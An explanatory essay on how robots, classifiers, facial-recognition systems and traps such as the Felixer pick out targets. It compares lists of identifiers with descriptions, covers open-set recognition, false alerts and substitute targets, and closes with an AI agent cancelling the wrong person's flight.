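Each tag number should belong to only one fishing pot, so a robot that finds two pots with tag 7 can detect the error and stop to request help. If it were searching for "abandoned" pots instead, finding two that passed the test would not indicate an error, since many pots can be abandoned. The robot can also cross off each number once it has lifted a pot for it, so with a list of twelve, the fishers can lose at most twelve pots by mistake. A bad description does not limit how many pots the robot can wrongly lift.

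However, the formula states what the test should do, and the robot can't make it true. If the real pot 7 is out at sea and a pot with a copied tag is in the bay, exactly one pot passes the test, and it is the wrong one. The test has worked as designed, but the robot has not carried out the order, which is still about the pot the diver saw. So the argument correctly describes how the robot finds its targets, but it is wrong about what the order means.

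### Keeping a name on the right object

Roboticists call the general problem anchoring. *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data* (Coradeschi and Saffiotti, 2000) defined it as linking each symbol to the percepts that come from the object it names, and keeping that link correct over time. A symbol is a name in the robot's program, such as pot-7, and a percept is the sensor data from one object. The robot has to find the object to create the link, track it while it stays in view, and reacquire it after losing sight of it. One of the paper's two example systems was an unmanned aircraft for watching traffic, where a car can disappear under a bridge and come out among similar cars. *Perceptual Anchoring of Symbols for Action* (Coradeschi and Saffiotti, 2001) added partial matches and indefinite references, so anchoring also covers an order for "a pot".

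To find an object again, a robot has to decide whether something it perceives is an object it has already named. The system in *Symbolic Learning and Reasoning with Noisy Data for Probabilistic Anchoring* (2020) keeps a record of each object, called an anchor, with a unique name and a time, and uses a matching function to make this decision. For example, a robot may be sent to lift a pot named pot-7. If the function wrongly matches another object to pot-7, the robot lifts the wrong object. If the function fails to match the real pot-7, the robot gives that pot a new name, such as pot-31, and keeps searching for a pot it has already passed.

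In *Learning from Implicit Information in Natural Language Instructions for Robotic Manipulations* (2019), the robot measures attributes such as position and colour, then uses a classifier trained on examples to decide whether to create a new anchor (its record of an object) or extend an old one. This supports the argument about lists, because the robot identifies "the same object" with a class test, applied to pairs of readings instead of single objects.

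Jang and Kim (2026), in *Context-Nav*, give a concrete version for a robot that maps a house. If the centre of a newly observed object is close enough to that of a known one, the robot merges the two at once. Otherwise it divides the space that each observation fills into small cubes, called voxels, and calculates

$$s(A,B) = \frac{|S_A \cap S_B|}{\min(|S_A|, |S_B|)},$$

where $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the two sets of cubes. It merges the observations if $s$ exceeds a threshold. Suppose the robot first saw only the front of a chair, filling 40 cubes, and later sees the whole chair, filling 100, of which 36 are the same. Then $s$ is 36/40, or 0.9, so the partial view can still match. But both steps go by position. If someone swapped the chair for another of the same size while the robot was in the next room, the robot would carry on using the old name.

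Robots can also recover from some failures. Broxvall, Coradeschi and colleagues classified the ways anchoring fails and used planning methods that allow for uncertainty and include actions to gather information. They tested these methods on a mobile robot with a colour camera.

Tracking can go wrong even when the robot sees every object clearly. Suppose pot 7 lies ten metres along the channel and pot 30, which is in use, lies at twelve. Between two camera frames, a surge moves both pots two metres, to twelve and fourteen. A simple tracker gives each new detection the name of the nearest old position. It therefore gives the name pot-30 to pot 7, now at twelve metres, and the remaining name, pot-7, to pot 30, now at fourteen.

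Researchers who work on multi-object tracking call this an identity switch. The robot has correctly located both pots and classed them as pots, so a detection test would show no error. Later frames may not correct the mistake, because each one follows smoothly from the last, so a single early switch can leave the wrong name on a pot for the rest of the run. A robot with the description order doesn't need names, so the switch would do no harm as long as the robot judged each pot afresh before lifting it.

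### Coordinates, tracks, looks, tags and keys

Identifiers differ in how much has to happen before the wrong object passes. The table starts with the easiest to satisfy by accident.

| Identifier | How the wrong object passes | How the right object fails |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate | Something else comes to lie at the listed place | It moves |
| Track | It passes close to the right object, or appears where the robot expects it | It is out of view for too long |
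| Appearance | It looks similar | Weed, damage or bad light changes its look |
| Tag | Somebody moves or copies the tag | The tag is dirty or lost |
| Cryptographic key | Somebody steals the key or moves the chip that holds it | The chip breaks or loses power |

The tide can carry a pot away from its listed coordinates, but a tag is usually false only if a person has tampered with it. With a cryptographic key, the robot sends a random number to a chip on the pot, and the chip returns an answer that only a holder of the secret key could calculate. A recorded answer won't work again because the next random number will be different. But the answer proves only that the chip is there, so if a fisher moves the chip to another frame, the robot will lift that frame instead.

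The right-hand column doesn't follow the same order. A robot that requires a key can't recognize pot 7 when the pot's battery is flat, although any diver could read its tag. An office should accept this if its main concern is lifting the wrong pot, but it might prefer a weaker identifier if it worries more about leaving pots behind.

### A list of seeds

The ranking also depends on the object. A coordinate is a poor identifier for a crab pot but a good one for a seed, because a seed stays more or less where it was planted. The FarmDroid FD20, a solar-powered field robot, sows the crop and records the exact position of each seed, according to FAO's *FarmDroid FD20*. It later weeds by hoeing wherever it planted nothing. *Experience with the Farmdroid FD20 field robot* (Alföldi, Alföldi and Dierauer, 2020) is a film of Swiss farmers using it for the first time to sow sugar beet.

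This list gives the positions of the beets the robot must spare. The robot applies a kind of closed-world rule, treating any plant away from those positions as a weed, so it never has to recognise weeds. But it also spares a weed that comes up right beside a beet. ESM Magazine's *Südzucker Tests Crop Protection Solution* reports that the robot has difficulty in this area close to the plant, and that the sugar producer Südzucker plans to use the robot together with spot spraying.

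Seeds that never come up leave stale entries. Kimmel, Schumacher and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative applied analysis of six robotic-assisted weeding systems in sugar beets*, ran a trial in Germany in 2024 after heavy rain had compacted the soil, and estimated that about half the seeds had failed to emerge. They had sown 106,000 seeds per hectare, so a robot with a seed list would have protected some 53,000 empty spots in each hectare, along with any weeds growing there. (Their count of 5.1 to 5.6 plants per metre of row would actually mean nearly full emergence at that sowing density. The estimate of half fits only if the counts are per square metre.)

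None of the six systems in the trial used seed positions. Two that recognised crops or weeds by camera removed up to 80 per cent of the weeds within the rows, compared with 67 per cent for ordinary spraying. The worst of the six uprooted 5.5 per cent of the beets, which Kimmel and colleagues attributed mostly to crusted soil rather than recognition errors. A robot with a perfect seed list could also lose beets to crusted soil, so the trial doesn't show which method is better.

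### Faces on a watchlist

Police watchlists provide some of the best data on how often a machine picks the wrong person. In live facial recognition, software compares every face that passes a camera with pictures of people on a list and alerts officers when the similarity score reaches a threshold. NIST, the American standards agency that tests such software, uses two error rates. In NIST (2021), $N$ is the number of people on the list, $T$ is the threshold, and $R$ is the number of top-scoring candidates that somebody examines.

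$$\text{FPIR}(N,T) = \frac{\text{searches for unlisted people that return any candidate at or above } T}{\text{all searches for unlisted people}}$$

$$\text{FNIR}(N,R,T) = \frac{\text{searches for listed people that miss the right one in the top } R \text{ at or above } T}{\text{all searches for listed people}}$$

The false positive identification rate is how often a system matches someone who isn't on the list, and the false negative identification rate is how often it misses someone who is. Raising the threshold, the similarity score required for a match, lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate. A detective with a photograph can set the threshold to zero and look through the top candidates by eye. A street camera needs a threshold above zero, because officers can't examine candidates for everyone who walks past.

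The length of the list matters as much as the quality of the software. Let $f$ be the chance that comparing two different people gives a false match. If the comparisons are independent, an unlisted passer-by sets off a false alert with probability

$$\text{FPIR} = 1 - (1-f)^N \approx Nf.$$

With a list of 1,000 people and a false match rate of one in a million, this is about 0.1 per cent. Suppose 50,000 people walk past, ten of them are on the list, and the software detects 90 per cent of listed people. The other 49,990 set off about 50 false alerts, while the ten set off 9 true ones. About 85 per cent of the alerts are wrong, even though the software errs only once in a million comparisons. With a list of 10,000, there would be nearly 500 false alerts and still only 9 true ones. (Real comparisons aren't independent, since a man who resembles one person on the list may also resemble that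 person's brother. This can only reduce the number of passers-by affected, so $Nf$ is an upper limit.)

*MPS LFR Deployments 2026*, from London's Metropolitan Police, records a deployment on nearly the same scale. On 23 July, cameras at Oxford Circus scanned an estimated 50,465 faces against a list of 18,100. At one false match per million comparisons, that would have produced about 900 false alerts. The force recorded twelve alerts, none of them false, although it marked one as unconfirmed. Over 30 and 31 August, at four sites in west London, it scanned about 292,700 faces and recorded 221 alerts, one of them false. That is one false alert in about 5.5 billion comparisons, so the false match rate in the worked example is thousands of times too high for this system at its threshold of 0.64. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) shows a similar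 result for a day in December 2025, when that force scanned 40,766 faces against a list of 9,233 and recorded 15 alerts, none of them false.

These records don't include a detection rate, because nobody counts the listed people who walk past unnoticed. There may have been twelve or forty listed people at Oxford Circus that day. To measure misses, a tester has to add volunteers to the list and send them past the cameras.

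Even a very low false positive rate doesn't guarantee that most alerts are right. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces and got one false alert and no true ones. That is a false positive rate of 0.0003 per cent. According to BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, the Metropolitan Police gave the same rate for more than three million faces in its annual report for 2025. Either hardly anyone on the list came through the stations or the cameras missed them.

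Errors can also fall more heavily on some groups. The BBC article reports that eight out of ten of the Metropolitan Police's false alerts involved people from black ethnic backgrounds. The force called this disparity statistically insignificant because the sample was small, but its significance depends on the ethnic makeup of the people scanned. If half of them were black, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about 5 per cent of the time, and if 40 per cent were, about 1 per cent of the time.

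A false match is also hard to dispute on the spot. South East Londoner reports that officers held a man named Thompson for 30 minutes and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents. The documents were a second identifier, probably better than his face, but the officers gave the facial match more weight.

A correct match shows only that the person is the one on the list, not that the entry is still current. Of the twelve alerts at Oxford Circus, four led to an arrest, one to another outcome and seven to no action. The force doesn't give reasons, and some of the seven may have been routine checks, but an out-of-date entry would also lead to no action.

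The software is still improving, according to its makers. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor, reports first place in NIST's latest face tests with a list of 12 million people, and over 40 per cent fewer errors on visa and border pictures than its 2025 entry, but it doesn't give the error rates themselves. When people cooperate, fingerprint software can keep both misses and false positives low. In a NIST test, software from the company Identy missed one listed person in 10,000 at a false positive rate of one in 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *Identy joins NIST fingerprint biometrics performance evaluation with strong results*.

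### Any laptop or that laptop

Robot navigation allows a more direct comparison of lists and descriptions. In category navigation, a robot told to "find a bed" can go to any bed. In instance navigation, it has to reach one particular object among others of its kind, such as a white dresser with a mirror on top. Methods for category navigation stop at the first object that fits. *ProCompNav* (2026) points out that the first object seen in instance navigation may not be the right one, so the robot has to keep exploring.

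Among older benchmarks, ObjectNav tests the search for categories of object, and Instance Image Navigation (2023), GOAT-Bench (2024) and InstanceNav (2024) test the search for particular objects. Every test in CoIN-Bench (2025) includes several look-alikes. The table shows how often each method reached its goal, with figures from Jang and Kim and from *SuperNav* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

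| Method | Any object of the category | One particular object |
|---|---|---|
| VLFM (2024) | 63.6% | 14.9% on InstanceNav, 0.0% on CoIN-Bench |
| ApexNav (2025) | 76.2% | Not reported |
| UniGoal (2025) | Not reported | 20.2% on InstanceNav, 2.6% on CoIN-Bench |
| Context-Nav (2026) | Not reported | 26.2% on InstanceNav, 11.3% on CoIN-Bench |
| SuperNav (2026) | 86.5% | 78.0% on its own tasks |

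The CoIN-Bench figures are for kinds of objects absent from the training data. VLFM's drop is the easiest to interpret because it received only the category in the instance tests, so 14.9 per cent is roughly how often a search for any object of the right category ends at the target. The test rules differ, but the distance rule doesn't explain the drop, because InstanceNav accepts a stop within a metre of the target, which is more lenient than the category test.

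Context-Nav receives a full description of the object and checks both its appearance and its surroundings. On another part of CoIN-Bench, Jang and Kim found that the success rate fell from 20.3 to 12.5 per cent without the appearance check, and to 12.0 per cent without the surroundings check. The robot can find the right dresser only if the description is specific enough to exclude the others.

SuperNav, which lets a general-purpose AI model decide where to go, has a much smaller gap between the two tasks. It scored 78 per cent at finding particular objects and 73.3 per cent on a different category benchmark. This suggests that better models may remove much of the difficulty. But Zhang and colleagues built the particular-object tasks themselves, in different scenes, so the 78 per cent isn't comparable with scores on CoIN-Bench.

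Sometimes the order doesn't contain enough information for any model to identify the object. In *Ask When It Pays* (2026), the robot is told only "Find a laptop" in a home with several, and has to question the user to learn which one to find.

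## What a description lets in by mistake

Under the description order, the robot has to decide whether each object it finds is an abandoned pot. It would normally use a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort images into classes. Suppose the harbour office trains one on pictures of abandoned pots, pots in use and rocks, and the robot then comes across an oyster cage, which was in none of the pictures. The classifier can output only the three labels it learned, so it will give the cage one of them.

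### A confident label for an oyster cage

Most classifiers of this kind are neural networks. The network calculates a raw score $v_j$, called a logit, for each class $j$, and the softmax function turns the scores for all $N$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{v_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{v_i}}$$

The table shows invented scores for a real abandoned pot and for the oyster cage.

| | Abandoned pot | Pot in use | Rock |
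|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for an abandoned pot | 6 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Probabilities | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| Scores for the oyster cage | 1 | −2.5 | −4 |
| Probabilities | 96% | 3% | 1% |

The cage doesn't look much like anything in the training pictures, so each of its scores is five points lower. But softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, so the probabilities are the same. If the robot lifts anything with a probability above 90 per cent, it lifts the cage too. Even with a very unclear image, at least one of the three classes must have a probability of a third or more, because the three probabilities add up to one.

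The office could add a fourth class, "other", and train it on pictures of junk. This would help with the kinds of junk the office thought of. But nobody can train a network on every possible unknown object, as Bendale and Boult (2015) pointed out in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*.

### Open space

Scheirer and colleagues formalised the problem in 2013 as open-set recognition. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) defines it by contrast with the closed-set task, where every test image belongs to one of the known classes $\mathcal{C}$. In the open-set task, test images can also come from unseen classes $\mathcal{U}$, so the system must return a score for whether the image belongs to any known class, as well as a probability for each known class.

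To see where the errors come from, suppose the robot measures only the width of an object. In training it met starfish of every width from 10 to 30 cm and pots of every width from 50 to 70 cm, and it learned to call anything wider than 45 cm a pot. It makes no mistakes on the training data, but it would also call a sunken dinghy a pot. Scheirer and colleagues called the region far from all training examples open space, and defined open-space risk as the share of the accepted region that lies in it:

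$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $f(x)$ is 1 if the classifier accepts $x$ as a pot and 0 if it doesn't, $O$ is the open space, and $S_o$ is a region that contains the open space and all the training examples. The definition doesn't specify how far "far" is. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) describes a later definition, in which open space is everything beyond a distance $r$ from every training example.

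If $r$ is 10 cm and $S_o$ covers widths up to 200 cm, the open space runs from 80 to 200 cm. The robot accepts everything from 45 to 200 cm. Open space makes up 120 cm of that 155 cm range, so $R_O$ is 120/155, or about 0.77. A robot that accepted only widths from 45 to 75 cm would do just as well on the training data and have an open-space risk of zero.

A classifier that accepted almost nothing would also take little open-space risk, so the full task is to minimise a sum. *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) writes it as $R_O(f) + \lambda_r R_\varepsilon(f)$, where $R_\varepsilon$ is the error on the training data and the constant $\lambda_r$ sets how much that error counts. The same paper gives the measure Scheirer and colleagues proposed for how open a test is:

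$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times |\text{training classes}|}{|\text{testing classes}| + |\text{target classes}|}}$$

The vertical bars stand for the number of classes, and the target classes are those the system has to recognise. If the robot trains on three classes, has to recognise all three and meets only those three in the test, openness is zero. Adding five unfamiliar kinds of object to the test raises it to $1 - \sqrt{6/11}$, or 0.26. If the robot has to recognise only one of its three training classes and the test contains only those three classes, the formula gives an odd result, an openness of −0.22. The 2018 survey *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* later recalibrated the formula.

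Openness also does not account for what the unknown objects look like. Five kinds of wire cage would cause the robot far more trouble than five kinds of fish. Vaze and colleagues found that the choice of unknown classes affected performance much more than openness did.

### Two ways to reject the unknown

Bendale and Boult's method, OpenMax, replaces softmax with a version that includes an "unknown" class. It works as follows:

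1. Run the training images through the network, keep those it classifies correctly, and average their scores for each class. The average for abandoned pots might be 6, 2.5 and 1.
2. Measure how far each of these images is from its class average, and fit a Weibull curve (a standard model of extreme values) to the largest distances. The curve gives the probability that an object at a given distance is an outlier.
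3. For a new object, take the classes with the highest scores and reduce each score according to the object's outlier probability for that class. Reduce lower-ranked classes less.
4. Add up the amounts removed and use the total as the score for "unknown".
5. Apply softmax to all the scores, including the new one. Reject the object if "unknown" comes first or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

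The oyster cage's scores are about 8.7 units from the average for abandoned pots. Suppose the curve gives an outlier probability of 0.99 at that distance, and for simplicity we revise only the top class, "abandoned pot". That class's score falls from 1 to 0.01, and "unknown" gets 0.99. After softmax, the probabilities are 71 per cent for "unknown" and 27 per cent for "abandoned pot", so the robot leaves the cage alone.

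Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, a network that sorts images into 1,000 classes. They used 50,000 images from those classes, 15,000 from 360 other classes, and 15,000 artificial "fooling" images, which people can't recognise but such networks label with near certainty. OpenMax got 9,847 more of the 80,000 right than the plain network, and 3,450 more than softmax with the best threshold. It was unlikely to reject an unknown class that was only a slight variant of a known one, which is a serious problem for a robot that is trained to recognise crab pots and may encounter eel traps.

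Vaze and colleagues then showed that a classifier's accuracy on known classes accounts for much of its ability to reject unknown ones. They measured rejection by AUROC, the probability that a random image of a known class gets a higher "known" score than a random image of an unknown one. Across the small benchmarks then in use, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95. With 1,000 known and 1,000 unknown classes from ImageNet, a large image collection, the correlation was 0.88 when the unknown classes resembled the known ones and 0.63 when they did not.

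They also proposed rejecting objects by their highest raw score instead of their highest probability. In the table above, this would separate the pot (6) from the cage (1), although their probabilities are identical. With this change and better training, a plain classifier beat the best published results on four of six benchmarks. But AUROC only measures ranking, so someone still has to choose the score below which the robot leaves an object alone.

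Since then, models have trained on such large collections of images and text that it is hard to say which kinds of object are unknown to them. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, tested 37 models that match images with words on 560 phrases for open-world concepts. Later models did not necessarily recognise more of the concepts, and models that improved overall did not improve in every category. The test measures recognition rather than rejection, so it doesn't contradict Vaze and colleagues. But an office can't assume that a model will recognise an oyster cage just because the model is new.

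### Radar images of vehicles

Synthetic aperture radar builds an image of the ground from echoes collected along a flight path, and it works at night and through cloud. For more than 25 years, the standard test of vehicle recognition in such images has been MSTAR, a public dataset covering ten military vehicles. Networks now score about 99 per cent on it. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a larger dataset with 40 civilian vehicles and argued that results under MSTAR's ideal conditions cannot show that the problem is solved.

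*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tested this by blanking out either a square around the vehicle or everything outside that square, before both training and testing. The table gives the average accuracy over three training runs of the same type of network.

| Images | Whole image | Vehicle removed | Vehicle only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 74.9% | 98.5% | 10% |
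| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes as in training | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

On MSTAR, the network still reached 73.3 per cent accuracy when a larger square hid everything except a 16-pixel border of ground. The network can evidently tell many of the vehicles apart by the ground around them. In new scenes the ground led to errors, and accuracy rose by eight points when Shaya hid the background. A network already trained on some 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more, scoring 79.2 per cent on MSTAR with only the border visible.

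Shaya also tested networks with incomplete reference images. Networks trained on every vehicle type only from an angle 45 degrees away from the test angle scored 22.4 per cent. When most types also had training images at the test angle, accuracy on the few remaining types fell to 9.0 per cent, and the network misclassified most images of those few as types that had the extra training images. This suggests that adding reference images for some vehicles can cause a network to misidentify other vehicles as those vehicles. It wasn't a full open-set test, because the training data included the few remaining types from another angle and the network had no option to reject an image.

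### Asking for something that is not there

Newer detectors take a description in ordinary words, such as "wire cage without a buoy", and draw a box around whatever fits. In early benchmarks for this task, every description fit something in the picture. *GRES* (2023) and *GREC* (2023) extended the task to descriptions that fit several objects or none, using a dataset called gRefCOCO. According to *GREx* (2026), the dataset now has 259,859 descriptions, of which 34,537 fit nothing in their picture. These must still have some connection to the picture, because a detector could reject irrelevant ones too easily.

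*GRES* measures performance on them by no-target accuracy:

$$\text{N-acc} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of no-target descriptions for which the model correctly marks nothing, and $FN$ is the number for which it marks something. One minus this figure is how often the model returns an object when none fits. *GREC* reports that methods that had scored about 85 per cent on the older data did noticeably worse on gRefCOCO. Some of that drop came from descriptions that fit several objects. *Does it Really Count?* (2026) proposes a similar test for models that count objects, which should answer zero when asked to count cats in a picture of cars.

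Current models still draw boxes around absent objects, and Yang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching MLLMs to Say No*, trace this to training. If every training picture contains the object, guessing a box is better than answering "none", because a random box may occasionally overlap the object and "none" is always wrong. Adding pictures without the object makes the models start answering "none" even when the object is there, because "none" is much easier to learn than the right coordinates.

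Yang and colleagues make the model try refusing during training and give it 1 point for a good box, 0 for a bad box and −1 for refusing when the object is present. They report a better balance between the two errors. This scoring ranks a bad box above a refusal when the object is present, which is reasonable for searching photographs but not for lifting crab pots. A robot that refuses leaves one abandoned pot on the bottom for another day, whereas a robot that acts on a bad box may take a fisher's working pot.

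*Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory* (Paul, Butani and Martinson, 2026) measured the error on a household task. A robot had stored between 100 and 1,000 images of an apartment and had to find an object in them or report that it was absent. The test covered eight apartments with 100 requests each, and 30 per cent of the requests were for absent objects. SAM 3 is a detector that estimates whether an object is in an image before locating it.

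| Method | Absent objects reported absent | Present objects found |
|---|---|---|
| Search captions, language model decides | 8.5% | 76.8% |
| Run SAM 3 on every image | 67.6% | 72.5% |
| Search captions, run SAM 3 on the five best images | 92.5% | 63.8% |
| The same, but a language model makes the final decision | 77.5% | 78.3% |

In the first method, the language model receives only captions, which can't mention everything in an image, so it has to guess what else is there. If someone asks for dish soap and a caption mentions a kitchen sink, the model may infer that the soap is there. As a result, the robot reported finding more than nine in ten of the absent objects.

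Running SAM 3 on every image produces more errors on absent objects than running it on five, because each image adds another chance of a false detection, just as each name added to a police watchlist adds another chance of a false match. If errors are independent, a false detection in fewer than one image per thousand would be enough to produce the 32 per cent error rate across 500 images. Searching only five images avoids most of these errors but misses more of the objects that are present.

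### A trap that shoots at cats

The Felixer is an automatic device that poisons feral cats in Australia. It squirts a toxic gel onto a passing animal, which swallows the gel when it grooms itself. Rickards, Read and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?*, describe how the early models chose their targets with four laser beams in a diamond. The device fires if an animal

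- breaks both side beams at once, at about the same distance from the device,
- stays below the top beam,
- doesn't block the bottom beam for longer than a walking cat's legs would, and
- moves at about the usual speed of a cat or fox.

Other animals can share the shape and way of moving that this rule describes. Rickards and colleagues ran Felixers in photo-only mode at sites in Tasmania and New South Wales, and recorded 4,376 passes by identifiable animals.

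| Animal | Passes classed as targets |
|---|---|
| Feral cat | 48.11% |
| Tasmanian devil (528 passes) | 23.10% |
| Common wombat (25 passes) | 12% |
| Eastern grey kangaroo (45 passes) | 6.66% |
| Spotted-tailed quoll (507 passes) | 0.19% |
| Eastern quoll (154 passes) | 0% |

The researchers had expected trouble with quolls, spotted marsupial predators about the size of a cat. But the spotted-tailed quoll has shorter legs than a cat, so its body probably blocks the bottom beam, and quolls tend to bound past, while cats walk. The endangered Tasmanian devil moves more like a cat.

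How much harm a mistake does depends on the species. One cartridge holds 8 mg of poison. Based on the lethal doses in the paper, if each animal swallowed a full cartridge, the poison would kill half of devils weighing 1.9 kg, half of wombats weighing 5.3 kg and half of kangaroos weighing 28 kg.

The same rule did much better in the desert. In *Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats*, a six-week trial in South Australia, the trap fired at none of 1,024 non-targets. In *Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps* (2024), Pedler, Read and colleagues ran the traps with live poison for 30 months in New South Wales. The traps fired at 292 of the 1,144 cats that passed, one fox and 11 non-targets: nine kangaroos, a bilby (a small marsupial) and a tumbleweed in a dust storm. The kangaroos had all been moving slowly on all fours. The traps fired at 2.25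 per cent of passing kangaroos on a looser setting and 0.41 per cent on the strict one.

Pedler and colleagues put the Felixer's accuracy on non-targets at 99.93 per cent, but most of the non-targets that passed the device were easy to tell from a cat, including 2,389 vehicles and over 5,500 small rodents. Of the 304 shots, 3.6 per cent were at the wrong thing. Both figures are correct, but the second is more useful for judging what the device will hit.

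Neither figure applies in a place with different animals. Reardon-Smith's *The bush turkey among the cats* (2025) reports that when rangers took Felixers to rainforests and islands, the devices fired at koalas, bush turkeys, wallabies and lambs. The manufacturer has since added a camera with image recognition, which rangers have to train at each new site. In the desert trial, the camera model never fired at a non-target in 601 nights of use. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because at the older models' error rate, a trial of that length would average only one or two such shots, and would have about a 20–25% chance of having none. South West NRM's *Deploying AI in the war against feral cats* describes a further trial of the upgraded device in Western Australia, which ran for just over a year across 2025 and 2026.

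The Australian guidance *Feral cat management tool* now requires at least two weeks in photo-only mode at each site, and forbids poison if the device misidentifies more than 0.5 per cent of off-target animals. This would have ruled out the older models wherever devils are common. The check is less reliable for rare animals. Even with no errors, it takes about 600 passes to be 95 per cent sure that the error rate is below 0.5 per cent, and few sites will have 600 wombat passes in two weeks.

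### Twelve right and sixteen wrong

The crab-pot robot has the same problem. Suppose it encounters 12 abandoned pots, 200 other objects of kinds included in its training data (including the pots in use), and 50 objects of kinds absent from that data.

| Objects | Number | Share it lifts | Lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned pots | 12 | 98% | 11.8 |
| Familiar objects that are not targets | 200 | 3% | 6 |
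| Objects of an unseen kind | 50 | 20% | 10 |

The robot finds nearly every target and rejects 97 per cent of familiar non-targets, but it brings up 16 other objects along with about 12 abandoned pots, so more than half of what it lifts is wrong. If the office had tested it only on familiar objects, it would have expected six wrong lifts. Objects the robot had not seen in training make up a fifth of the non-targets but account for ten of the 16 mistakes. Training it to accept only 1 per cent of familiar non-targets would prevent just four of those mistakes.

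The sixteen wrong lifts also don't depend on how many abandoned pots there are. In a bay without any, the robot would still bring up sixteen objects by mistake.

### Right about the pot, wrong about the order

All sixteen are errors of recognition, because the order was to lift abandoned pots and the robot lifted things that weren't. A robot can also recognise its target correctly and still remove something the office wanted to keep, because the description itself was wrong. Write $W(x)$ if the office wants $x$ removed, $D(x)$ if $x$ fits the description in the order, and $M(x)$ if the machine accepts $x$. The two errors are then

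$$M(x) \land D(x) \land \lnot W(x) \quad \text{(wrong description)}$$

$$M(x) \land \lnot D(x) \land \lnot W(x) \quad \text{(wrong recognition)}$$

Under the Texas rule, any trap in the water on the closing date counts as abandoned, so a volunteer who removes a trap whose owner forgot the date has recognised it correctly. If the result seems unfair, the legislature has to change the rule, because recognising traps more accurately wouldn't help. One can tell the two errors apart by asking whether somebody who knew all the facts about the object would agree that it fits the words of the order.

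Better recognition can make a wrong description more harmful. The Felixer is meant for feral cats, but a pet cat has the same shape and walks the same way. In the desert trial the devices fired at only about a quarter of passing cats, so a pet would often have got past. A device that recognised every cat would hit every pet that came within range. Under the Australian guidance, owners can protect a pet with a Bluetooth tag that switches the Felixer off when the animal comes near.

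Whether a mistake is a fault in the description or a recognition error can depend on whose description counts as the order. The tumbleweed met every condition of the engineers' laser rule, so if that rule was the order, the rule was wrong. If the order was the park managers' instruction to kill feral cats, the system made a recognition error. Similarly, the engineers of a crab-pot robot might turn "abandoned" into "covered in weed and without a buoy". If the robot then hauled up a pot that fit this description but that somebody was still fishing, it would have followed the engineers' rule but not the harbour office's order.

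## When the intended target is missing

The robot in the last example would lift the wrong things even if all twelve abandoned pots were in front of it. If the pot it was sent for is missing, it may also bring back something else. A substitute target is an object that a system acts on in place of an intended target that is gone or that it cannot find.

Suppose an officer orders the robot to bring in the abandoned pot by the red marker. She means pot 7, but the tide has carried it off. The robot could still come back with something in any of these ways:

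- Pot 13, which is also abandoned, has drifted to the marker. It fits the order, so the robot lifts it.
- An oyster cage lies by the marker, and the robot's classifier wrongly accepts it as an abandoned pot.
- Nothing by the marker passes. After an hour the robot lowers its threshold from 90 to 60 per cent and lifts a working pot that scored 70.

We can call these a true fit, a false fit and a loosened criterion. As before, $D(x)$ means that $x$ fits the description. Let $M_0(x)$ mean that the machine would have accepted $x$ at the start, and $M_t(x)$ that it accepts $x$ now. For any object $x$ other than pot 7,

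$$D(x) \land M_0(x) \quad \text{(true fit)}$$

$$\lnot D(x) \land M_0(x) \quad \text{(false fit)}$$

$$\lnot M_0(x) \land M_t(x) \quad \text{(loosened criterion)}$$

The officer can prevent a true fit by giving a more exact order, but preventing a false fit requires better recognition. Loosening is harder to judge because it is sometimes right. For example, if pot 7 has only rolled ten metres from the marker, a robot that widens its search will find it.

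### Do descriptions invite substitution?

One argument for lists is that a description practically asks for substitutes:

1. The system acts on whatever fits the description.
2. The object its operator had in mind is gone.
3. Something else fits.
4. Nothing in the order distinguishes that thing from the intended one.
5. So the system acts on the wrong thing.

Premise 1 is true of a simple system, but a designer can add conditions, such as requiring a person's approval before each lift. A rule to stop whenever two things fit the description wouldn't help here, because with pot 7 gone, only pot 13 fits it.

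Premise 2 assumes that the operator had a particular object in mind. If she ordered the robot to remove any abandoned pot, she had no particular pot in mind, so pot 13 isn't a substitute for anything. The argument therefore covers only what Donnellan called referential uses of descriptions.

Premise 3 depends on what else is in the bay and how long the robot looks. Suppose the robot checks pots in random order, wrongly accepts each of the forty working pots with probability 3 per cent, and stops at the first pot it accepts. If pot 7 is there and the robot always recognises it, the robot brings in a wrong pot 42 per cent of the time. If pot 7 is missing, the robot may have to check all forty, and the chance rises to $1 - 0.97^{40}$, or 70 per cent. So a missing target makes a false fit more likely even if nothing else in the bay changes.

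Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, prove that if everything an agent is allowed to look up is the same in two situations, it is equally likely to act without asking in both, which limits how much caution can achieve. They apply this to a request to cancel a flight for Sophia Silva, when there may be one reservation in that name or two. The same reasoning applies when the caller's reservation is missing. If the only Sophia Silva left in the system is a stranger, an agent that has only the name is as likely to cancel the stranger's flight as it would have been to cancel the caller's.

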